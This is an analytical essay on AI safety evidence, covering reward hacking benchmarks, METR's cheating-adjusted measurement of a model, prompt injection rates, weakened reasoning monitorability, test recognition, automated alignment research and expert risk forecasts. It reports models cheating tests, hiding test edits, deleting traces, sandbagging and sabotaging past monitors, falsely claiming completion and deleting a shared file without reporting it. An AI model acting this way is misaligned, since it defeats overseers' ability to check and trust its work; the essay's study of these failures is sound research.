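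But a model can understand values without acting on them. A model that can predict what a kind person would write can also predict what a fraudster would write, since both take much the same knowledge of people. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) describes a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein and then found a file of another agent's designs. The model wrote that looking at the designs or copying them would be wrong, and then opened the file.

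The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour in its own tests, where some models reasoned about whether an action counted as cheating and then cheated anyway, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Soares told Persuasion about users whose model admitted it had been wrong to alter a program's tests, then altered them again and hid the change. User reports are weak evidence alone, but they fit what AISI found. In these cases the models could describe the right behaviour, so teaching them more about human values would probably not have helped.

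### Reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. Their examples were mostly harmless. Agents had won video games by exploiting glitches, and an evolutionary program that was meant to design a circuit to keep time had instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC. They suggested using a sandbox to isolate agents from their reward, but a sandbox did not stop OpenAI's agents in July 2026. They also suggested trip wires, which are tempting loopholes that a developer plants and monitors, but warned that a capable agent might recognise them.

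CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often AI models cheat. In ten kinds of task, it leaves an answer where the model can find it and doesn't forbid using it. Infobae reported in September 2026 that cheating rates ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* later reported rates of 11% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok.

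Other tests give different rates. AISI ran five models 475 times each on hacking tasks with explicit rules, and the models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In December the security company Gray Swan (2026) found that several OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Astra, cheated less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time on the same test, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

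Astra therefore cheated in almost half of the cases on one test and in fewer than a tenth on another. This may be partly because CheatBench doesn't forbid the shortcut, so it counts some behaviour that a user might not mind. Results also vary within CheatBench, where Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 5% of certain game tasks and in every knowledge-work task. A single cheating rate therefore means little, though large differences between models on the same test are more informative. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks that training methods matter a lot. This is encouraging, because developers can change how they train. But AISI compared only five leading models, which is too few to refute the 2016 prediction.

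Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating, but not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's own infrastructure.

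### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

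METR usually measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. Sol's result was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval was 13 to 11,400 hours.

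METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 16 months of progress even if task lengths double every 3.6 months. METR relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Any deadline estimated from task lengths therefore also depends on a judgement about how to count cheating.

### Whether penalties teach concealment

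Developers could respond by penalising every case of cheating they catch. Christiano argued in his November lectures that this sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to the transcript. A penalty applies only to cheating that the grader notices, so training favours both honest work and unnoticed cheating. If the honest solution is very hard and the grader is easy to fool, the model may learn to fool the grader.

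Christiano's main example is the July attack. In his account, reported in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), the agents' activity surged after they realised evaluators would penalise them for cheating. Many also deleted their traces, according to MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). This is good evidence that agents may hide cheating when they expect a penalty. It is weaker evidence that earlier penalties taught them to hide it, because the attack was an accident and offers no comparison with agents trained without penalties.

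Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that developers may be unintentionally training models to evade monitors, and that until recently this was mainly a theoretical worry. The change of tactics that Kouremetis found is consistent with this concern, though his models were responding to instructions rather than training.

If Christiano is right, a fall in detected cheating is ambiguous. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of tasks and monitors catch 80% of those cases, so developers see cheating in 16% of tasks. After more training, they see it in 4%. The model may now cheat in 5% of tasks, with monitors still catching 80% of cases, or it may still cheat in 20% of tasks, with monitors catching only 20% of cases.

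METR shares this worry. It took Sol's fairly open misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies, and it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults. Gray Swan's low rates are less open to this objection, because testers who design a scenario can check it for particular kinds of cheating. But a model that recognises a test can behave well during it, and METR saw Sol reason about being in an evaluation. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano still expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models.

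### Hostile inputs

By 2014 researchers knew that an imperceptible change to an image could make a neural network confidently mislabel it. Manipulated inputs became more dangerous once models could read web pages and emails and act on what they read. A language model receives its user's instructions and any outside material as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide a command in a web page that the model may follow, which is called prompt injection.

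At the end of 2025, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reported that attackers who get ten attempts succeed about 50% of the time. A year later, iAfrica reports, Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run. The tests differ, so they don't establish a trend. The best models are probably much harder to attack than most were a year earlier, but that doesn't protect companies that run Nemotron.

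Attackers also don't have to stop after 15 attempts. If each further set of 15 had an independent 2.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 30 sets succeeded would be

1 − 0.977^30 ≈ 0.50.

That is 450 attempts, which is few for an attacker who can automate them. The sets are probably not independent, since a model that resists one attack may resist similar ones, but attackers can also learn from their failures. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

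### Supervising work that people cannot check

In 2016, the main difficulty with supervision was how much human time it took. Amodei and colleagues imagined a user who could judge an agent's work well after studying it for a few hours, but couldn't do that for every training example. They proposed training a model to predict the user's judgement from a limited number of examples. Christiano later helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works this way and made ChatGPT possible. The method greatly reduced the problem for work that people can judge.

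Work that people can't judge however long they study it is a harder problem, because a model then has no reliable judgement to learn to predict. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. Leike's team at Anthropic made little progress on hard tasks in 2025. Christiano thinks people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

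AISI considers cheating especially dangerous in fields where success is hard to verify, and Help Net Security quotes it naming AI safety research as one of them. This complicates the plan to automate alignment research, because a model that cheated at it could leave people wrongly believing they had a solution.

OpenAI had set up a programme called Superalignment for this problem in July 2023. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led it and aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by the programme's launch. Like Leike today, they wanted an automated alignment researcher to do much of the work, which would take a lot of computing power. In May 2024 both men left the company and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority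 than products, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

The programme was meant to run for four years, until July 2027, but lasted only about ten months. Its end is little evidence of how hard the problem is, because the team never had the time it had planned for. It does show why a forecast that depends on promised resources should allow for the chance that they won't be provided. Suppose someone in 2023 had given the team a 40% chance of success with its full resources and 10% without them, and had put the chance of OpenAI providing them at 50%. Their overall estimate would have been 25%.

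### Side effects

The trouble with vases was that a designer could never list them all. A penalty for breaking a vase doesn't protect the wall or the electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising change in general:

reward = task reward − λ × d(s, s₀).

Here d is the distance between the world's present state, s, and its state at the start, s₀, and λ sets how heavily that distance counts. A robot trained on this reward would also try to stop everybody else from changing anything. A designer could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The group also considered penalising an agent's influence, measured by how precisely it can control what happens. This measure would count a button that cuts power to a million homes as almost no influence,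 because the button can only be on or off.

Researchers later tested such ideas in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to reach a place without leaving the world in an irreversible state. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports that one method avoided side effects to some degree by treating the stated reward as an incomplete description of what the designer wants.

Language models have made the listing problem much less important, because they have learned from text that people don't want their vases broken. Agents built on these models still do damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case from Gray Swan's tests in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and didn't report it. An agent could know that nobody wants their files deleted and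 still make this mistake by not checking who was using the file. Gray Swan counts such cases as reward hacking, so its overall rates don't show whether side effects are becoming rarer.

### What the record can support

Any estimate of the next safety problem's chances based on these five histories depends mostly on what counts as success. If only the problem of understanding human values counts as solved, the success rate is one in five. If every problem that has become easier counts, it is at least four in five. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record, would give the next problem a 29% chance in the first case and a 71% chance in the second.

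The result also depends on which problems are included. Using only the problems on the 2016 list would leave out understanding human values, the clearest success. The five cases are also not independent. Pretraining helped with both understanding values and the original problem of side effects, so counting these as two successes would count the same luck twice.

The record is more useful as evidence about how well researchers foresee problems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described reward hacking very well, years before it became a practical problem. The paper did not estimate how much work any of its problems would need, so the record can't show whether people are good at judging difficulty. It also did not anticipate that better text prediction would do more to reduce side effects than the remedies it proposed. A forecaster should therefore leave some probability for solutions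 that nobody is working on.

New technology also brings problems that were not on the list. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment. Help Net Security describes a model that gave unsafe instructions in unrelated areas after developers trained it to give insecure coding advice. The unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents were another new problem. A remedy for reward hacking might have prevented the misalignment that Anthropic studied, but it would not necessarily have stopped the agents from organising themselves.

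## Whether results on today's systems carry over to stronger ones

Nearly all the evidence about safety methods comes from models that already exist, but the hardest safety problems concern models that don't exist yet. People who expect today's methods to keep working rely on an argument with two premises:

1. A method works on current models.
2. Later models will resemble current ones in the respects that matter for the method.

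A method that works on today's models will probably work on later ones if they are similar in the respects that matter. Those respects depend on the method. Training a model on people's ratings of its work requires people who can tell good work from bad. Monitoring a model's written reasoning requires a model that writes down what it is really doing. A new model may therefore be similar enough to its predecessor for one method and too different for another.

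A good track record can't establish the second premise by itself. If a method has worked on eight generations of models in a row, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a 90% chance of working on the ninth. But the rule assumes that the ninth generation comes from the same process as the first eight, which is the point in dispute.

### Why later models may be similar

AI systems have improved gradually so far, so a safety method has usually had to carry over only to slightly stronger systems, and developers can test and repair it after each step. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether developers will always get that chance or will at some point have to succeed on the first try.

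Training methods also tend to stay the same for a while. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of their own. If AI that can do most expert work arrives soon, he expects developers to build it in much the same way, so it plausibly won't be scheming either. One advantage of short timelines is therefore that they leave less time for the technology to change.

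There is some direct evidence that results carry over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, took training methods that had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models and applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvements held in all ten cases, on tests that had not been used to develop the methods. However, the largest model had only 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and people can still judge everything a model of that size does.

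Training methods can also change suddenly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped Transformers in GPT-6 Astra. A looped Transformer passes information through the same layers several times before it produces the next word, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. The safety experts who objected were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

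### Why the resemblance may break down

Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode" because today's models "aren't really superhuman yet". Greenblatt similarly told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human level.

An example from Carlsmith shows how this could happen. A detective hears a detailed and consistent alibi from a suspect called Bob and believes it, partly because Bob could hardly have invented anything so good. Suppose the detective began with even odds, and that an innocent suspect tells such a story 90% of the time and a guilty one 10% of the time. The chance that Bob is innocent is then

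0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If Bob were a superintelligence, he could tell an equally good story when guilty. He would have a 90% chance of telling a good story whether he was innocent or guilty, so hearing one would leave the chance of innocence at 50%. The detective's method would no longer provide evidence, even though it hadn't changed. This can happen even if capability rises smoothly, so gradual progress only partly answers the worry.

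Stronger models may also be better at recognising tests. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the crude example of an AI agent that helps to build a test and names the file "scheming_test.py". Models can also tell who wrote a text from clues that a human reviewer would not think to check. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, developers will measure a rate of 5%. If its successor behaves just as badly in real tasks but recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.5%, and the new model will look ten times safer.

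Stronger models can also do things that weaker ones can't. A model that can't find unknown security flaws will never exploit one, whatever its inclinations, so its clean record isn't evidence of how a model that can find them would behave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the range of possible actions, including deceiving people, to expand "radically" once AI systems become more powerful than humans, so he thinks problems are particularly likely to appear then.

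### Experiments that stand in for future systems

Researchers can't test a superintelligence, but they can reproduce some of the difficulties it would cause. One approach uses model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw. Carlsmith cites 2025 work by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who examined whether auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models.

Such experiments can prove that a kind of misalignment is possible and show that a technique fails, but they are less good at showing that a technique is reliable. If auditors found the flaw in 30 out of 30 models, they might still miss one flaw in ten, because a technique with a 90% success rate would get a perfect score about 4% of the time (0.9^30). The result would also apply to flaws that researchers had thought of and knew how to create, but a flaw that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find.

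Another approach imitates the gap between people and a superintelligence by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. Researchers train the strong model using only the weak model's judgements, some of which are wrong, and see whether it merely learns to repeat the mistakes. They measure success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct supervision − weak model's score).

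Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong one would reach 80% if trained on the right answers. If weak supervision brings the strong model to 70%, it has recovered half of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents in April 2026. Human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, according to Claw Times, and their best result closed 23% of the gap. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% in five days, after 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. In the example above, closing 23% of the gap would mean 64.6% correct answers, and closing 97% would mean 79.4%.

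This is an impressive result on a problem that closely resembles the one people will face. But the agents could improve their methods because the experiment had correct answers to score them against. People who supervise a superintelligence won't have these, so they would have to choose a method beforehand and trust that it carries over. Carlsmith suggests gathering evidence in steps about whether it will. Researchers could train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2, which they can still check. They could use the result to estimate how well the model would generalize from difficulty 2 to difficulty 3, which they can't check. He adds that this doesn't work on a scheming model, since it could behave well on every problem people can check.

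### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

At least one important safeguard has already weakened from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that monitoring Astra through its written reasoning works less well than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

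OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

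As with detected cheating, fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or weaker monitoring. Astra also did better on other alignment tests, so it probably is better aligned, but developers could be more confident of this if monitoring had not weakened. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the July attack a day early, but that estimate is for agents that recorded much of their misconduct in writing.

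The decline was not a complete surprise, since a 2025 paper co-authored by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo points out. An experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites, also supports Christiano's worry about penalties. Training a model not to show bad intentions in its reasoning hid its reward hacking without removing it.

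### What automated researchers have achieved

If today's methods don't carry over, new ones will be needed, and many people hope that AI will find them. The study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026, is the best evidence so far that this could work. It targeted ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), prompt injection, reward hacking and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score.

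Each method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, not the 50% of an ordinary average, so agents could not do well by improving only the easiest benchmark. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, with 82% for deception. These methods also reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations used as a further test.

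For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

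The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test their ideas and revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the people 20%, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The study does establish that agents can easily try far more ideas than people can, and that some of these work.

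The researchers also had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the early Opus was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

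All this work was on failures that people already knew how to measure. The study did not test research whose results are hard to judge, such as scalable oversight, or failures too new or rare to have a benchmark. It also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that Hubinger expects to cause the worst problems. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow when a failure appears only after days of work by an agent, because each experiment then takes much longer. Capability research, where feedback is easier to get, might pull ahead.

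A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. None of these attempts became a reported result. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

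### Mathematics, where a program can check the result

In mathematics, people can use an AI's results without trusting the AI, because it can write its proof in Lean and a program can then check every step. When an OpenAI model settled a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code, which people can rely on without reading.

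Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models on unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. In the run published on 1 September, Astra solved two of the 68 and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, and the whole effort cost over $220,000.

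The number rose quickly after that. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved by humans or AI. Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. AI can evidently make fast progress on hard research when a machine can check the answers.

Even here, people have to judge for themselves whether the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Bloom checked this for the statements that AI had written. For an Erdős problem, an expert can compare a few lines of code with a sentence of mathematics. But nobody can write "this model is aligned" in a form that a program could check, so most of the difficulty of alignment is in the part that people have to judge themselves.

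### The circularity objection

Using an AI to find out how to make AI safe seems to require an AI that is already safe. A misaligned AI could sabotage the research, and people would have to rely on its results before they knew whether the AI was trustworthy.

In the usual plan, as in Garriga-Alonso's chain of models, people first make sure that a fairly weak agent isn't scheming, and each agent then helps them assess its successor. Errors can accumulate. If each assessment has a 97% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.97^10, or about 74%.

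Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no agent schemes. Agents learn to produce research that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Current models already claim more than they have achieved. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

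They also worry about how people will combine the results. Suppose three studies find a new model safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1%. But if half of each study's 10% comes from one assumption that they all share, the chance is about 5%, fifty times higher. Studies by copies of the same model are likely to share assumptions, and there may be thousands of them. In most sciences somebody would eventually discover the mistake, but here people might discover it only after deploying a misaligned system.

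Carlsmith had replied to the charge of circularity in April 2025. He distinguishes empirical alignment research, in which experiments can show whether an idea works, from conceptual research, in which people can judge an idea only by thinking and arguing about it. An overall case that a superintelligence is safe is partly conceptual. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher mainly through empirical work, which they can check. That researcher could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. He compares this to building an AI that can do a lot of physics, which doesn't require the engineers to do a lot of physics themselves.

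He is less confident about scheming. The first AIs that are capable researchers may not scheme, or people may be able to detect scheming and train it away. If neither is true, people could still use a scheming AI for work that they can check thoroughly, but he thinks this prospect should scare everyone. Such an AI might also hold back its best ideas, and checking its work would not reveal this.

This reply shows that the plan isn't circular in principle, and the August study supports its first step. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that empirical research is harder to check than it looks. An agent that tests another model has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the scenario and how to interpret the result, and an error in any of these can make a dangerous model look safe.

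Carlsmith proposes several ways to test how far AI can extend people's judgement. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. These experiments need somebody who already knows the right answer. Using the same kind of AI assistance to evaluate a safety case for a superintelligence would mean assuming that it also works when nobody knows the answer.

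## Expert estimates and forecasts, and how far to trust them

Most published forecasts about AI are about catastrophe or the arrival of AGI, and very few are about whether researchers will solve AI safety problems. Three questions on this topic appear on Metaculus, a website that lets anyone forecast future events and combines their answers into a community prediction.

### Three forecasts about solutions

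The broadest question is whether anyone will solve the control problem before the first "weak" AGI. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, a contest essay from April 2022, explains that the control problem includes alignment and other ways to keep an AI safe, such as restricting its actions. The essay describes weak AGI as a single system that meets four criteria, perhaps the hardest of which is a text-based Turing test. At the time, forecasters gave a 10% chance that a solution would come first. Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* later showed a median of 1% and a mean of 4.5% from 212 forecasters, probably in December 2024.

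Forecasters may have come to expect AGI sooner without coming to think the problem was harder. In April 2022, their median date for this AGI was 2037, about fifteen years away. If the median wait then fell to three years while the expected time to a solution stayed the same, a 10% chance of solving the problem first would fall to about 2%, assuming both times follow exponential distributions.

The question also resolves No if a solution arrives after weak AGI but before superintelligence. In October 2026, Metaculus's median forecasts were September 2027 for weak AGI and another 28 months until superintelligence. A solution in 2028 could therefore be in time for the systems that worry Hubinger most and still count as a failure.

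NMorrison (2023) asks on Metaculus whether OpenAI will announce by 30 June 2027 that it has solved the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment. The question opened on 5 July 2023 and repeats the wording of the goal OpenAI had set for its Superalignment programme. In June 2026, the Metaculus forecast was 1%, based on 218 forecasters.

This number reveals little about how hard alignment is, because the question is about an announcement. Another company might solve the problem, or OpenAI might have a good method and prefer not to make such a bold claim about it. OpenAI also dissolved the team in 2024, so nobody there has to report on the goal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody solves the problem by the deadline, a one in three chance that it is OpenAI if so, and a 30% chance that OpenAI then announces it in these terms. The chance of a truthful announcement is

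0.10 × 0.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.01.

Someone could therefore agree with the 1% estimate and still think a solution is ten times as likely. The wording could also make the number too high, since OpenAI might announce a solution that doesn't work.

Two markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, show how much the wording matters. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* is about superintelligence, and the statement must come by the end of 2029. An interview in which Sam Altman says OpenAI could do it safely with its current techniques is enough for a Yes, if no other senior leader disagrees. This market stood at 21%, with only 12 traders. *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* was about OpenAI's goal, but Yudkowsky was the judge. Under its rules, the end of the team counted as failure, so it resolved No without anybody learning whether the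 team's approach could have worked.

The remaining Metaculus question asks what percentage of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. It opened in January 2025 and should resolve in January 2030. The community prediction has moved a lot:

| Date | Forecasters | Median forecast of the share |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 14 | 23.6% |
| March 2025 | 25 | 29.8% |
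| July 2025 | 33 | 30.6% |
| September 2025 | 35 | 40.6% |
| June 2026 | 37 | 19.8% |

These figures are forecasts of the share of experts who will be satisfied, not probabilities that alignment will be solved. The forecasters were also very unsure. In July 2025, Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) gave a one in four chance that the share would be below 16% and the same chance that it would be above 51%. The median then halved between September 2025 and June 2026 although only two new forecasters joined, so most of the change probably came from existing forecasters revising their predictions.

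The survey could also give a misleading picture of the field. "Sufficient" might mean good enough for the models of 2029 or for a superintelligence, and an expert could well answer yes to one and no to the other. People who think the problem is solved may also stop being alignment experts, as Garriga-Alonso did when he left his job. If 40 of 100 experts are satisfied and half of those 40 leave, a survey of the remaining 80 will find 25% satisfied instead of 40%.

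### What AI researchers think about the difficulty

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey presented Stuart Russell's argument that it is difficult to give an AI the right objective, and asked how hard this problem was compared with other problems in AI. More than half of those who answered called it harder or much harder, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on. A journal published the survey in 2026, but the answers date from 2023.

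The question compares alignment's difficulty with that of other problems, so it doesn't measure how much work alignment will take. AI has also progressed quickly since 2023 on some of those other problems, notably mathematics, so a researcher who called alignment "harder" in 2023 was making a different comparison from one who says so today.

Most AI researchers don't work on alignment, and some know little about the arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis behind much of Carlsmith's argument. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Understanding the arguments may make people more worried, or people who find the subject silly may not bother to read about it. Only about 10% of the experts Field contacted responded, so the sample may also overrepresent people with strong opinions.

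### Individual estimates and their conditions

Individual experts more often give a probability of disaster. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, partly because current models are more aligned than he had expected. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. In his November lectures, Christiano said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip".

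| Source of the estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | AI causes human extinction | Not stated | No further progress on alignment | 5–8% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | Above 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Not stated | Fastest, easiest development | About 50% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | None | 25% |
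| Metaculus, October 2026 | Humans are extinct | Five years after AGI | AGI arrives | 1% |

Dalrymple thinks humanity will probably survive even if researchers make no further progress on alignment. His estimate is easy to misread as optimism about solving alignment. If he is right, more alignment research could lower the chance of extinction by at most eight percentage points.

Christiano's and Hubinger's estimates may be closer than they look. Christiano's figure is for a takeover, after which he thinks many people would probably die, though not necessarily everyone. If a quarter of takeovers killed everyone, a 50% chance of takeover would mean a 12.5% chance of extinction, close to Hubinger's figure. Christiano also hopes the real chance of takeover is much lower than 50%, because he doesn't expect developers to take the very fastest path. He still considers the risk exceptionally high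 with realistic policies, but gives no number for it.

Hubinger and Dalrymple, however, do seem to disagree. Both estimate the chance of extinction, and Dalrymple's condition should, if anything, make his number higher, since alignment research will probably continue. If his estimate covers at least ten years, the chance he gives extinction in Hubinger's decade can't be above 8%. Some of the gap may come from timing, since Dalrymple gave his estimate six months before the attack on Hugging Face and Hubinger gave his two months after it.

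Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long dismissed the risk of extinction. He doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, so he could expect no catastrophe soon even if he thought a superintelligence would be very hard to align. But he also thinks people will be able to build safe objectives into whatever systems replace language models, so he disagrees with Hubinger about alignment itself.

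Amodei's figure is hard to compare with any of these. "Really, really badly" could include a dictatorship that uses obedient AI, which would be a political failure even though alignment had succeeded. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), a commenter had the same problem comparing older estimates. Carlsmith's stopped at 2070 and covered one kind of scenario, another covered the next hundred years, and Christiano's at the time covered only one type of alignment failure. The commenter compared the numbers anyway but warned readers to be very cautious about the comparison.

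The Metaculus figures show that even one group of forecasters can look optimistic or pessimistic depending on the question. The site gives a 1% chance that somebody solves the control problem before weak AGI, and also a 1% chance that humans are extinct five years after AGI. In April 2022 its forecasters gave a 10% chance to a solution before AGI and a 59% chance that a superintelligence, if anyone built one, would lead to a good future. Even if every early solution led to a good future, the futures without one would have had to go well more than half of the time:

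(0.59 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.54.

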